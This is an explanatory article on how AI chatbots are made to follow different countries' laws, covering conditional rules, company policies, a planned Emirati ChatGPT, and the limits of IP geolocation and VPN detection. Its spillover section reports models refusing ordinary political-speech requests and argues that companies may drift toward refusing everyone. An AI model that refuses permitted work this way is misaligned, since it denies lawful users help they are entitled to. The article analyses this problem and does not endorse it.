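# Making one AI model follow different laws in different places, and checking that it does

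## What does it mean for one model to obey different laws in different places?

Companies usually offer the same AI chatbot in many countries, but the laws of those places differ on what people may publish, what minors may buy and what a business may do with personal data. To comply with all of these laws, a company has to make the model, or the system around it, behave differently depending on where the user is. Here, a *jurisdiction* is any territory with its own binding law, such as a country, a US state or the European Union.

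Suppose a 19-year-old asks a chatbot to find a shop that delivers and order a bottle of red wine. In the United States, the chatbot should decline to place the order. The legal drinking age is 21 in all 50 states, according to the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, and every state prohibits providing alcohol to younger people, with limited exceptions (such as a parent's consent) that vary by state. In Germany, a 19-year-old is old enough to buy the wine. Section 9 of the *Protection of Young Persons Act* (2002) bars shops and restaurants from selling spirits to anyone under 18 and other alcoholic drinks to anyone under 16, according to the English version from BzKJ, the federal agency for protecting minors in the media. Legislators wrote these rules for shops, bars and hosts, so a company that runs a chatbot has to work out what the rules require of software.

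### The parts of a deployed system

Several pieces of software stand between the 19-year-old's message and the reply. Together with the model, they make up the *deployed system* that the user interacts with. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec covers the model but not the entire product, which also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement.

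The account comes first, and it may hold a birth date, a billing country and facts from earlier conversations. If the company uses *age assurance* (any method of establishing a user's age, from a typed birthday to an identity check), the account is a natural place to keep the result.

Next the system needs a *location signal*, any evidence of where the user is. A common one is the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and reveals its approximate location. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*, a help page for its Claude chatbot, describes two uses of it. Claude may use a guess at the user's city or region to find local results, unless the user switches that off. Anthropic also infers the country or region to enforce its terms, prevent abuse and show the features available there, and users cannot opt out of this. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search*, ChatGPT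 may also estimate the user's location from the IP address for local results, while sharing the device's own location is optional and off by default. A system may therefore use the same address to find a wine shop and to check whether wine is allowed.

The *system prompt* is text that the provider or developer places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. Col and Chan (2026) note in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* that companies frequently include the user's location in it, which leads models to mention the place in unrelated answers. For the wine order, the system prompt might state that the user is 19 and in Germany.

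The model then drafts an answer. What it learned in training is stored in its *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, which are the same for the user in Ohio and the user in Bavaria. Any difference between the two answers must come from the text the model receives, from some part of the system outside the model, or from chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

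A *safety classifier* is a separate model that judges requests or answers against a written policy and can block them, before or after the main model runs. OpenAI offers one, gpt-oss-safeguard, that developers can run themselves. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies for it, including one on age-restricted goods and services, and encouraged developers to adapt them. Since the policies are plain text, a developer could write one version with a minimum age of 21 for American requests and another with a minimum age of 16 for German wine orders.

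The app comes last, and it determines whether there is an order button at all. *Geoblocking* means switching off a feature or a type of output for users who appear to be in a given place. xAI has done this with some of the image edits its chatbot Grok can make.

### Why companies serve one model

A company could in principle train a separate model for every country and build the local law into its weights. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported for the news site Semafor that OpenAI does not retrain its models for local markets because the cost would be prohibitive. Instead, it adjusts an existing model with further training. Most governments also have no model of their own. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that only a few countries can develop frontier models, and that the rest need a way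 to adapt the best available one. The premise is hard to dispute, though OpenAI has an interest in the argument because it sells that adaptation.

Law also changes faster than models do. *Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang et al., 2025) uses the example of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant. Some countries allow its sale over the counter, others require a prescription, and sports bodies have at times banned it as a performance enhancer. U.S. states differ on how shops may sell it and how much a customer may buy at once, and Oregon and Mississippi have dropped their prescription requirement since 2022. A company that had trained such rules into fifty sets of weights would have to keep retraining them.

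It isn't always clear what counts as "one model". Albergotti described a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI was preparing with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, for the government of the United Arab Emirates, with extra training on the local dialect and possibly with content restrictions. That version would have its own weights, derived from the shared ones. Ordinary users in the Emirates would keep the global ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to restrict only content that Emirati law prohibits, and to notify users when it did.

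In products it offers directly to consumers, OpenAI allows localization to alter language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented", and each response must indicate what kind of content the company removed for legal reasons and why. In an earlier version of the rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised further transparency when it significantly adapts behavior because of local laws. It is less clear whether the consumer commitments apply to a version built for a government. One person who worked on the Emirati project told Albergotti that the country hoped for a chatbot whose political line matched the monarchy's.

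### Speech, audience and data

Local laws place different kinds of duty on a deployed system. Some restrict what the model may say. For example, Thailand's lèse-majesté law makes it a crime to insult the king, so a company with users there has a reason to prevent its model from writing a leaflet against him, no matter who asks.

Other duties depend on who is asking. The wine order, for example, would be lawful in either country if the customer were 30, and is a problem in Ohio only because of the customer's age. OpenAI made ChatGPT for Teens, its product for younger users, in response to the same concern.

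A third group of duties governs what happens to the user's data, and these may apply regardless of the answer's content. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* reported Google's confirmation that users in those two states cannot ask its photo app to edit their pictures. Google gave no reason, but the likely one is biometric privacy law. The editing tool requires a feature that groups photos by recognizing faces, and PetaPixel's *Conversational Photo Editing Tool on Google Photos is Illegal in Two States* (2025) quoted the law professor Frank Fagan on how both states restrict the storage and transmission of face geometry and voiceprints. Despite its headline, the PetaPixel article does not report that any court or regulator has ruled on the tool.

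Companies often respond to duties of this kind by not offering a feature in the places that impose them. When OpenAI began testing health features in ChatGPT, it excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) explained that local regulations there require additional compliance measures. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, lists only users in the United States as eligible.

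### The conditional rule as a function

A *conditional rule* is a rule of behavior that applies only to users in a given place or age group. It can be written as a function

R(q, j, a) = B

where *q* is the request, *j* the user's jurisdiction, *a* the user's age group, and *B* the set of things the system may do in response. Behavior here includes actions such as placing an order or storing a photograph as well as words. For the wine example:

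- R(order wine, United States, 18–20) = {explain the law, suggest an alternative}
- R(order wine, Germany, 18–20) = {explain the law, suggest an alternative, place the order}
- R(order spirits, Germany, 16–17) = {explain the law, suggest an alternative}

Even in this toy version, the age groups have to be fine enough for every law on the list. A system that records only whether a user is under 18 would treat the American 19-year-old as an adult and place the order.

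Janowicz and colleagues propose a related but looser formalism. They compare the distribution of a system's answers to a question in a given place with the distribution that would be locally appropriate, and call the system "geo-aligned" if the difference is below some tolerance for every question and place. Their example question is whether one can buy pseudoephedrine over the counter in the United States, for which the appropriate mix is 80% "with an ID", 15% "requires prescription" and 5% "careful with doping". They measure the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A system that answers "with an ID" 99.8% of the time has a divergence of about 0.77, while one that splits its answers 70/20/10 has a divergence of 0.029 and counts as better aligned.

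That measure suits customs and attitudes, where several answers are reasonable and the question is how much weight each deserves, but it suits legal prohibitions less well. Janowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a simple average of the gaps would overlook improbable cases, which can still include unlawful sales. A set of permitted behaviors represents prohibitions better because an answer is either in the set or outside it.

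The function takes the user's true place and age as inputs, but the deployed system has to guess both from the account and the location signal. If it guesses wrong, it selects the wrong permissions even if every later part works perfectly. Even a correct guess has no effect if the model doesn't use it.

### Missed application and spillover

A conditional rule can fail in two ways. In a *missed application*, the system does not apply the rule to a user the rule covers, as when the American teenager gets the wine. In *spillover*, the rule affects users, topics or tasks it was not meant to cover, as when the system turns the German away or refuses to give the American a recipe for coq au vin.

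The table below uses invented numbers. One hundred 19-year-olds in the United States and one hundred in Germany each ask four imaginary systems to order wine. The rule against helping them applies only in the United States.

| System | Refusals in the US | Refusals in Germany | Missed applications | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps everyone | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses everyone | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0% | 100% |
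| Goes by IP address, with some errors | 92 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 8% | 5% |
| Applies the rule exactly | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% |

An inspector who tested only from an American address could not tell the second system from the fourth. Both refuse every request the rule covers, and they differ only in how they treat everyone else. If the rule covered 5 of every 100 people who ask, the second system, which refuses everyone, would turn away 95 lawful customers to stop 5 unlawful orders. Failing to apply the rule can get the company fined, while wrongly refusing a customer in Munich mainly hurts the customer, because a regulator in Ohio has little reason to ask about it. A cautious company may therefore drift toward refusing everyone.

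### User location, subject matter and language

The 19-year-old in Ohio might ask in German, her first language, how old one has to be to buy wine in Munich, where she will spend the summer. Her language matches the country she is asking about but not the one she is in. The right answer is 16, and American drinking-age law doesn't prevent a chatbot from giving it. If she then asks for a bottle tonight, the law where she is applies. In both cases, the language she writes in should determine only the language of the reply.

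Existing models mix up the country a request comes from and the country it is about. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders around the world. It sent every request from an IP address in Australia, so that only the subject varied. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit political criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer for protests against the King of Thailand and cited lèse-majesté laws, though the request came from Australia.

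This looks like spillover from Thai law, but the Board could not establish the cause, which might be the training data, later adjustments or a deliberate restriction. The models' own explanations don't help much. Some cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, then wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles III. The Board used a small number of prompts. Every request came from Australia, so the results don't show how the same models would treat a user in Bangkok.

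The language of a question also affects which country's rules a model assumes. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven American and Chinese models 60 short questions about matters such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Mandarin, without naming a country. They ran the questions under three system-prompt conditions and labeled by hand which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed. When the system prompt demanded a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English questions assumed American rules and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese questions assumed China's. All seven models leaned the same way. Without that demand, the English answers were often general or compared several countries, which is safer when nobody has named a country.

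Wang and Suresh do not claim to have isolated the effect of language, since translation changes wording and providers may add hidden instructions. Language is still a poor signal of location, as they point out, because immigrants, international students and diaspora communities often write in a language unconnected to the law they live under. The study also measures which country's law a model describes, not which law the deployed system obeys. A chatbot can explain Chinese pension rules to someone in Toronto without breaking any Canadian law, though it misleads a user who wanted the Canadian rules.

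Some rules depend on both the user's location and the subject of the request, so they apply only when someone in a particular place asks about a particular place. Janowicz and colleagues give the example of Kashmir, which India and Pakistan dispute, and note that Google Maps draws administrative borders differently depending on where the user is.

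## How do developers turn a country's law into rules for a model?

A developer who wants a model to obey a statute has to rewrite it as a conditional rule. In his report on the Emirati version of ChatGPT, Albergotti wrote, for example, that if a country prohibited the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, users who asked about gay rights might get a message that their request violates the law there. Russia banned such "propaganda" among minors in 2013 and extended the ban to all ages in 2022.

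Suppose a country has a statute that reads, "No service may promote same-sex relationships to the public." A developer has to decide what those words cover, which users the rule applies to, what the model may still do for those users, what it tells them, and which other rules outrank this one.

### Interpreting vague wording

"Promote" could mean urging people to enter a same-sex relationship, describing such relationships favorably, or mentioning them at all. Only the broadest reading would justify the message in Albergotti's example, because the user merely asked a question. "To the public" is also unclear, because a chatbot's answer goes to one person who requested it.

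Courts usually settle such doubts after a prosecution or lawsuit, so the developer has to choose a reading before then. TechNews' *歐美 AI 監管死線逼近* (2026), an article from a Taiwanese technology site about approaching regulatory deadlines in Europe and the United States, describes AI companies as reluctant "quasi-interpreters" of law. The companies have to turn statutes that are often vague and differ between jurisdictions into specific instructions a chatbot can follow.

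A company's interpretation of a law can affect more people than a court's. A defendant can appeal if a prosecutor stretches the word "promote", but a user whose chatbot declines to discuss gay rights may not know that anyone interpreted a statute, and has no obvious place to contest the interpretation. If the company published its interpretation, local lawyers and regulators could tell it whether it had gone too far or not far enough.

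OpenAI says that dozens of its people have contributed text to the Model Spec, with input from legal, policy and global affairs staff, among others. The resulting rules are general. The section on local law in the October 2025 version names no country or statute (OpenAI, 2025). It instructs the model to operate within applicable legal constraints, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. OpenAI can explain what each statute requires in more detailed policies or in a system message. Otherwise, the model has to interpret the law itself during a conversation.

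OpenAI's general argument for explicit rules supports writing down an interpretation of the law in advance. The company concedes that a model might work out the right behavior with enough research and thought, but argues that specific guidance makes behavior more consistent across similar prompts and easier to understand. It also uses short examples of borderline cases, usually with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. In one example, a user types only "legal insider trading". The model should explain when company insiders may lawfully trade shares, and a refusal counts as a violation. A similar pair for the imaginary statute could show an explanation of the history of the gay rights movement as the acceptable answer and a refusal to discuss it as the violation.

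### Choosing the condition and the response

A rule's condition has to match the people the statute protects or restricts. Under the 2013 wording of Russia's law, a developer would have needed to know the user's age as well as their location, because a rule that covered everyone in Russia would have kept lawful material from adults. Since 2022, the developer has needed only the location.

The response has to match the conduct. Refusing every conversation on the subject is easy to build and easy to check, but it goes further than a ban on promotion. If the developer reads "promote" as "advocate", the rule can be narrower. In the notation used for the wine order:

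- R(write a speech for a Pride rally, imaginary country, any age) = {explain the law, give factual background}
- R(explain the history of gay rights, imaginary country, any age) = {answer in full}

A model can obey a law without enforcing it against the user. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec forbids the model to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. OpenAI itself monitors for violations of its usage policies and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. A model that follows the Spec would therefore decline to write the rally speech but would not report the person who asked for it.

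### What OpenAI has promised

On February 6, 2026, OpenAI published a position on localization that addresses the two remaining decisions, on notice and on rank. OpenAI limited localization to language and tone and promised to label legal omissions. The October 2025 Model Spec already required the model to say what type of information was removed and why, without disclosing the removed content, and to identify anything added because of a legal requirement.

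A good notice tells users what the answer leaves out. For the rally speech, the model could write that it has omitted campaign material because the country's law prohibits promoting same-sex relationships. The message Albergotti imagined would instead tell users that their question was illegal, which may be false and could frighten them.

OpenAI ranks instructions by five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline, from highest to lowest. The section on local law is at the system level. Neither users nor businesses that build apps on the model can waive it by offering to accept the legal risk, but OpenAI can change how it applies through a system message. Root rules outrank it, so no country's law could make the model write sexual content involving minors, and a law ordering it to disclose a private citizen's phone number would conflict with the root rule on privacy.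 The company also makes compliance with local law subject to its "red-line principles", which exclude uses such as persecution and mass surveillance. OpenAI says the model will still provide safety-critical information where those principles require it.

The two documents differ on how far a local law can change the facts in an answer. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that localization should never override any principle above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". Objectivity is a user-level principle, which is above that level, so under this wording localization can override it only to comply with the law. In the February statement, OpenAI wrote that localization will not override the Spec's binding rules, gave the objective point of view as an example, and did not include the exception for legal compliance.

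The February statement and the Model Spec can be read as consistent. In the February statement, OpenAI expects to omit some content for legal reasons, and a user who learns of an omission at least knows that the balance of facts has changed. On this reading, a government can have facts removed if users are told, but it cannot have them quietly replaced. That rule is sensible, but OpenAI should state the exception wherever it states the promise. Someone who reads only the February page could conclude that no law will ever alter the balance of facts in ChatGPT, which the Model Spec does not promise.

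Tone is also harder to separate from substance than the rule implies. Suppose a law requires respect for the monarch, and a user asks for an assessment of his reign. A neutral answer lists four achievements and four criticisms. Dropping three of the criticisms would plainly change the balance. But if the model keeps all four and writes that the king "faced challenges with the press" when he closed three newspapers, the reader learns less even though the number of points is the same.

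OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, reorganized around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the red-line principles unchanged. The exception for legal compliance appears under that heading, so it has presumably survived. Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law, a change he dislikes, though this does not by itself give local law a higher rank. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize two updates between these versions, from December 2025 and August 2026, and list no change on local law in either.

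The Spec is also partly a target, which OpenAI aims to keep up to three months ahead of its models' behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow it. A promise of notice in every response therefore describes what OpenAI intends, and only tests of the deployed system can show whether users get that notice.

### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The January 2026 version lists the rule of law among many values that Claude should weigh, alongside political freedom and access to information. Anthropic also instructs Claude not to help a business take clearly illegal actions against its own users, such as collecting their data without authorization. Whatever the business wants, Claude should tell users what it cannot help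 with, so that they can look elsewhere, but it need not tell them why. OpenAI promises more when its models omit something for legal reasons, because the user should also learn the reason, but Anthropic's rule covers all refusals, including those unrelated to the law.

Google makes users responsible for obeying the law. Its prohibited-use policy for generative AI bars people from using the tools to violate applicable law. Its AI principles, as revised in February 2025, refer to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This global standard leaves open what happens when a national law falls below it.

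### A worked example

The table applies OpenAI's approach to the imaginary statute. It assumes that the developer reads "promote" as "advocate".

| Request | User's location | Response | Notice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the law here say about same-sex couples? | Inside the country | Answer in full | None needed |
| Give me the arguments for and against same-sex marriage | Inside the country | Answer in full | None needed |
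| Write a speech for a Pride rally | Inside the country | Withhold the speech, offer factual background | Campaign material left out, with the law as the reason |
| Write a speech for a Pride rally | Outside the country | Write the speech | None needed |
| How do I prevent HIV infection after unprotected sex last night? | Inside the country | Answer in full | None needed |

The request about marriage depends most on how the developer interprets the law. If the developer decided that listing arguments in favor counts as promotion, the model would have to leave out that side of the debate and say so, or decline to give either side. The first option gives the user an openly one-sided answer, while the second treats both sides equally but gives the user no information. Under the narrow reading, the model can present both sides, but a court could later disagree with that reading.

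The model would answer the HIV question fully even under a broad reading, because the information is safety-critical. Preventive medication has to start within 72 hours, so a user who got a refusal and looked elsewhere might start it too late.

Two laws can also conflict, when one requires what the other forbids. Two prohibitions don't conflict in this way, because a company can always satisfy both by staying silent. Suppose the imaginary country also has a secrecy law that forbids companies from revealing that they have withheld content at the state's demand. The company's home country has a disclosure law that requires it to tell users when it has withheld content for that reason. A user inside the imaginary country asks for the rally speech.

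| Reply | Ban on promotion | Secrecy law | Disclosure law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the speech | Broken | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Withhold it and say why | Obeyed | Broken | Obeyed |
| Withhold it without saying why | Obeyed | Obeyed | Broken |

Once the company withholds the speech, it cannot obey both the secrecy law and the disclosure law, and no fourth reply satisfies all three laws. Such a secrecy duty is plausible, since India's 2009 rules on blocking online content require strict confidentiality about blocking requests and the action taken on them, though those rules predate the widespread use of chatbots.

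OpenAI would face a similar conflict even without a disclosure law, because its own Spec directs the model to comply with local law and to disclose what it omits. The section on local law contains no instruction for a law that prohibits the disclosure. The Spec's tie-breaker, under which the model should default to inaction when two root principles conflict, doesn't resolve this. Local law is a system-level rule, not a root principle, and inaction here would mean withholding the speech without notice, as the secrecy law requires.

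### The Emirati version of ChatGPT

Albergotti's report on the version for the United Arab Emirates appeared on the same day as OpenAI's statement on localization. The details were still unsettled, but the country reportedly hoped that its government's chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI's other named pilot is much easier to reconcile with the company's promises. In that pilot, OpenAI is adapting ChatGPT to the local curriculum and teaching methods for students in Estonia.

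A political line would be the hardest change to reconcile with the promise of objectivity. The exception for legal compliance would cover it only if a law required it, not if a government merely preferred it. But OpenAI makes the promise only for products it offers directly to consumers. It encourages administrators of ChatGPT subscriptions managed by organizations to follow the same principles, but does not require them to. OpenAI has also pledged never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That pledge would not cover the Emirati version either if a political line came from additional training rather than a system message.

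OpenAI could defend such a product under its Spec, which lets customers steer a model's point of view within safety boundaries. A ministry that wants its assistant to present official policy resembles a company that wants its chatbot to recommend its own goods. The comparison is weaker if civil servants use the assistant to write letters, school materials or public guidance, because citizens would then read the government's position without knowing that a model trained to favor it had helped write the text.

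The red-line principles matter most here because they apply to every deployment, including those for governments. In them, OpenAI rules out using its models for manipulation at scale or for eroding participation in civic processes. A chatbot that favors a monarchy could cross that line, depending on who uses it and for what, and the wording leaves that judgment to OpenAI. The rule on notice may also apply. OpenAI's February statement lists it among the promises for consumer products, but the Spec applies it to any local deployment where the law requires changed responses. If the Spec's wording governs, the Emirati government's version would also have to announce each omission the law requires.

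OpenAI describes its consumer products as a safeguard because users can always turn to them for a transparent experience. This safeguard would be incomplete in the United Arab Emirates, because OpenAI plans to adapt the global ChatGPT to Emirati law too. Someone who compared the global version with the localized one could discover a political slant in one of them, but facts prohibited by Emirati law might be missing from both.

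### One rule everywhere, local rules or withdrawal

A company that faces conflicting laws can apply the strictest one everywhere, write a rule for each jurisdiction, or stay out of places whose laws it will not follow. Companies mix these approaches. OpenAI, for example, prohibits sexual content involving minors everywhere, plans to adapt ChatGPT to local law in the United Arab Emirates, and kept its health features out of Europe.

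Applying the strictest rule everywhere means the system doesn't need to know where the user is, so a wrong location signal can't make it miss a rule that applies. The company also has only one set of rules to test. The restrictions might be tolerable for alcohol, since a 19-year-old in Munich who can't order wine through a chatbot can buy it in a shop. They would be severe for speech, because Thailand's law would stop a Swede from criticizing the Thai king, the imaginary statute would stop a Canadian from writing a Pride speech, and the least tolerant governments would together decide what everyone could read. The approach also fails where one law requires what another forbids, because neither is stricter.

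One argument for local rules is that countries should govern themselves. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while the American constitution generally protects it from punishment. The two democracies reached different answers because of their own histories. If OpenAI applied the American answer in Germany, a company in San Francisco would override the German parliament's decision.

The argument is weaker where the people had no say in the law. The Emirates' rulers do not face elections, and a ban on criticizing a ruler makes it harder to find out whether the public supports the ban. Even an elected majority can silence a minority. Defenders of local rules can answer that a private company has no mandate to decide which governments deserve obedience. That is a serious objection, but a company that sets any red lines already makes some of these decisions. To refuse to assist persecution, for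 example, OpenAI must decide which laws amount to persecution.

International human rights law gives companies a firmer basis than their own opinion for interpreting local laws. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on expression must have a basis in law and be necessary for a listed purpose, such as national security or the rights of others. Under the United Nations' guiding principles for business, companies should comply with local law and, where it conflicts with human rights, look for ways to honor those rights. Courts have applied similar tests to some statutes. In 2017, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia's laws against gay "propaganda" violated freedom of expression. A company could rely on such rulings to justify the narrowest plausible reading of a similar statute elsewhere. But there aren't rulings for every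 country or law, and some countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, have not joined the Covenant. A ruling from the European Court also won't protect a company's local employees from a fine or an arrest.

A company can avoid complicity by withdrawing, as Google did in 2010 when it stopped censoring its Chinese search results and sent users to its Hong Kong site. But withdrawal also takes the product away from people who wanted help with homework or a business plan. Albergotti expects plenty of demand from people who want AI to make them more productive and have no interest in politically sensitive questions. He notes that users in countries with strict censorship may turn to open-source chatbots that run on their own machines without restrictions. That makes withdrawal less harmful to people with the skill and hardware to run one. Others might be left with a domestic service that omits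 the same facts without notice.

A company is less likely to withdraw from a country whose investors fund it. MGX, an Emirati investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. When Albergotti's report appeared, OpenAI was seeking a further $50 billion, and he thought Emirati capital might prove crucial. A company in that position needs to decide beforehand which demands would make it leave. OpenAI's rule on notice could set one such limit, because if a government prohibits the notice, the company cannot both obey the law and keep its promise to users.

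## How does the system work out which law applies to a user?

Even a well-written rule on Pride speeches can't work if the system can't tell whether a user is in the country. Companies rarely know this for certain. They have several location signals, some showing where a person is now and others where the person lives. Statutes differ on which matters.

### How accurate are IP addresses?

Every internet request arrives with an IP address, so most systems start by looking that address up in a database, usually one from a specialist vendor. The vendor divides the internet's addresses into blocks and assigns each block one location, so everyone in a block appears to be in the same place.

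This works well for countries. MaxMind, one of these vendors, estimates on its support page *Geolocation accuracy* that its products identify the right country 99.8% of the time. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four vendors' databases against 37,302 observations from known locations in 175 countries. Each database put fewer than 1% of them in the wrong country. The mistakes clustered in particular blocks of addresses, though. For example, two of the databases each placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States. A user in such a block may get the wrong country's rules on every visit.

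These figures mostly describe people who aren't hiding their location. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites receive the server's address, and MaxMind can locate the server but not the user. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, because many of them probably belonged to VPNs or shared connections.

IP geolocation is much less accurate at identifying a state or region than a country. MaxMind estimates that it gets the US state right about 80% of the time, and its *IP geolocation accuracy* gives a range of 55% to 80% for states and provinces worldwide. *A deep dive into the accuracy of IP Geolocation Databases* (Callejo, Gramaglia and colleagues, 2021) compared two commercial databases with more than two billion GPS readings from phones in Spain, France and Great Britain. The databases got the country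 right but put roughly a third or more of the readings in the wrong region.

State-level errors matter because American states are writing their own chatbot laws. Twelve have laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, according to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Connecticut's law forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions, while the others mostly require reasonable measures to prevent particular outputs.

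Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 American users, 1,000 of them in Connecticut, and its database identifies the right state for 80% of users in every state. The system recognizes 800 of the Connecticut users and misses 200. It also misplaces 19,800 of the other 99,000. If it places 1% of those in Connecticut, about 200 people outside the state get Connecticut's rule. They are only 0.2% of the users outside Connecticut, but a fifth of everyone who gets the rule. In practice, the system probably confuses neighboring states more often than distant ones, so New Yorkers would get Connecticut's rule more often than Californians.

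Users on mobile networks are harder to locate. Nabi and colleagues found a median error of 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, depending on the database, compared with 3 to 16 km on fixed lines. For scale, Connecticut is about 180 km from end to end. Nearly all of their mobile observations came from schools in developing countries, where the databases are also less accurate, so the error for an American phone may be smaller. But Callejo and colleagues compared cellular and Wi-Fi connections within the same three European countries and found errors about ten times as large on cellular.

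Network operators can help by publishing lists of where their own address blocks are located. Gasser (2026), in *Geoflaw*, examined more than 5,000 of these lists, which cover 1.6 million blocks. About 3,800 blocks had conflicting locations in different lists, and no list was authoritative for 26% of them, or only about a thousand blocks. A more common problem was that one in five of the lists he downloaded broke the standard format. Gasser works for IPinfo, which sells location data.

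### What other signals are there?

| Signal | What it shows | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Where the connection reaches the internet | VPNs, roaming phones, satellite and company networks |
| Device location | Where the phone or computer is | The user refuses permission or fakes the location |
| Billing country | Where the user's card or bank account is | Free accounts have none; people keep cards after moving |
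| App store region | Which country's store the user chose | People keep the old region after moving |
| Stated residence | Where the user claims to live | The claim may be false or out of date |

Device location is the most precise, because a phone can use GPS, but the user has to allow it. In the advertising data that Callejo and colleagues studied in 2021, only 18% of ad requests included a GPS location. Another 52% had a location inferred from the IP address, and 30% had none. Chatbot users may share their location at a different rate than the users of those apps, but a company can't count on having it.

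The other three signals have had much less public testing, so nobody outside the companies knows whether a billing country is right 90% or 99% of the time. They also indicate where a user lives, which may not be where she is. A German student who spends a term in Ohio may keep her German card, app store region and home address. A system that relied on them would apply the German drinking age while she was in Ohio.

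### Do laws follow where users are or where they live?

Two laws that restrict minors' use of social media show the difference. Neither is a chatbot law, but a legislator could use either test for chatbots.

Whether New York's SAFE for Kids Act applies depends on where the user is. The act restricts algorithmic feeds and nighttime notifications for minors without parental consent. It takes effect on January 25, 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. Under *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 1507* (2024), the act does not cover a platform's conduct if the user is "physically located outside of New York" at the time.

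Australia's age limit for social media accounts depends on where the user lives. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 who are "ordinarily resident in Australia" from having accounts. The law doesn't define that phrase or set a minimum length of stay, according to *Social media 'ban' or delay FAQs*, a page from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Platforms may look at signals such as whether someone uses an Australian device or network provider and whether they have changed the country in their account settings. International students under 16 may therefore lose their accounts if the signals suggest that they are staying for a significant period or indefinitely.

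A 15-year-old from Sydney who spends three weeks in New York could fall under both laws, because she still lives in Australia and is physically in New York. A New Yorker of the same age visiting Sydney for three weeks would probably fall under neither.

Other laws also differ in whether they depend on residence or presence. California's consumer privacy act protects the state's residents, including those who are temporarily away. The EU's data protection regulation can cover the dealings of a company with no establishment in the European Union with people who are in the Union, whether or not they live there. Summaries of a law can obscure which test it uses. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* describes California's companion-chatbot law as covering any company that offers such a system to "California users", wherever the company is. That could mean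 people who live in California or people who are there at the time. The statute's definition refers to a user in the state, which suggests presence.

In the notation for conditional rules, *j* is the user's jurisdiction. A system that serves both New York and Australia needs two values for *j*, where the user is and where the user lives, and each rule has to use the right one.

### What happens when the signals disagree?

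Location signals can disagree without any attempt to deceive, for example when a user is travelling. An Australian in Munich who joins the hotel's Wi-Fi will usually have a German IP address and an Australian payment card. If she switches to her phone's roaming connection, her IP address may become Australian again, because operators often route a roaming customer's data through the home network. A system that relied on the IP address alone would then switch her from German to Australian rules even though she hadn't moved.

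A VPN can produce the same combination of signals. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites through two commercial VPNs, and only one of the sites appeared to detect them. A VPN's advertised location may also be false. In the browser experiment in *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), 48 of 221 VPN servers (21.7%) were outside the country that the provider claimed. Apple's iCloud Private Relay is less of a problem because it replaces the user's address with one from the same general region, according to MaxMind, so a rule for a whole country should still work.

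If the system detects a VPN, it should not rely on the IP address and has to work out the user's location from other signals or ask. It could also refuse to serve anyone on a VPN, but many people use one for work or privacy, and most of them may be in places where the rule doesn't apply.

A residence rule is harder to evade with a VPN than a presence rule. Suppose an account has two years of Australian IP addresses and an Australian card, and a German IP address appears on the day a new Australian restriction begins. The user most likely still lives in Australia, whether he is traveling or using a VPN. Under a presence rule, the system would have to know whether he was really in Germany. But to infer residence this way, a company must keep a history of where its users have been, which is sensitive personal data.

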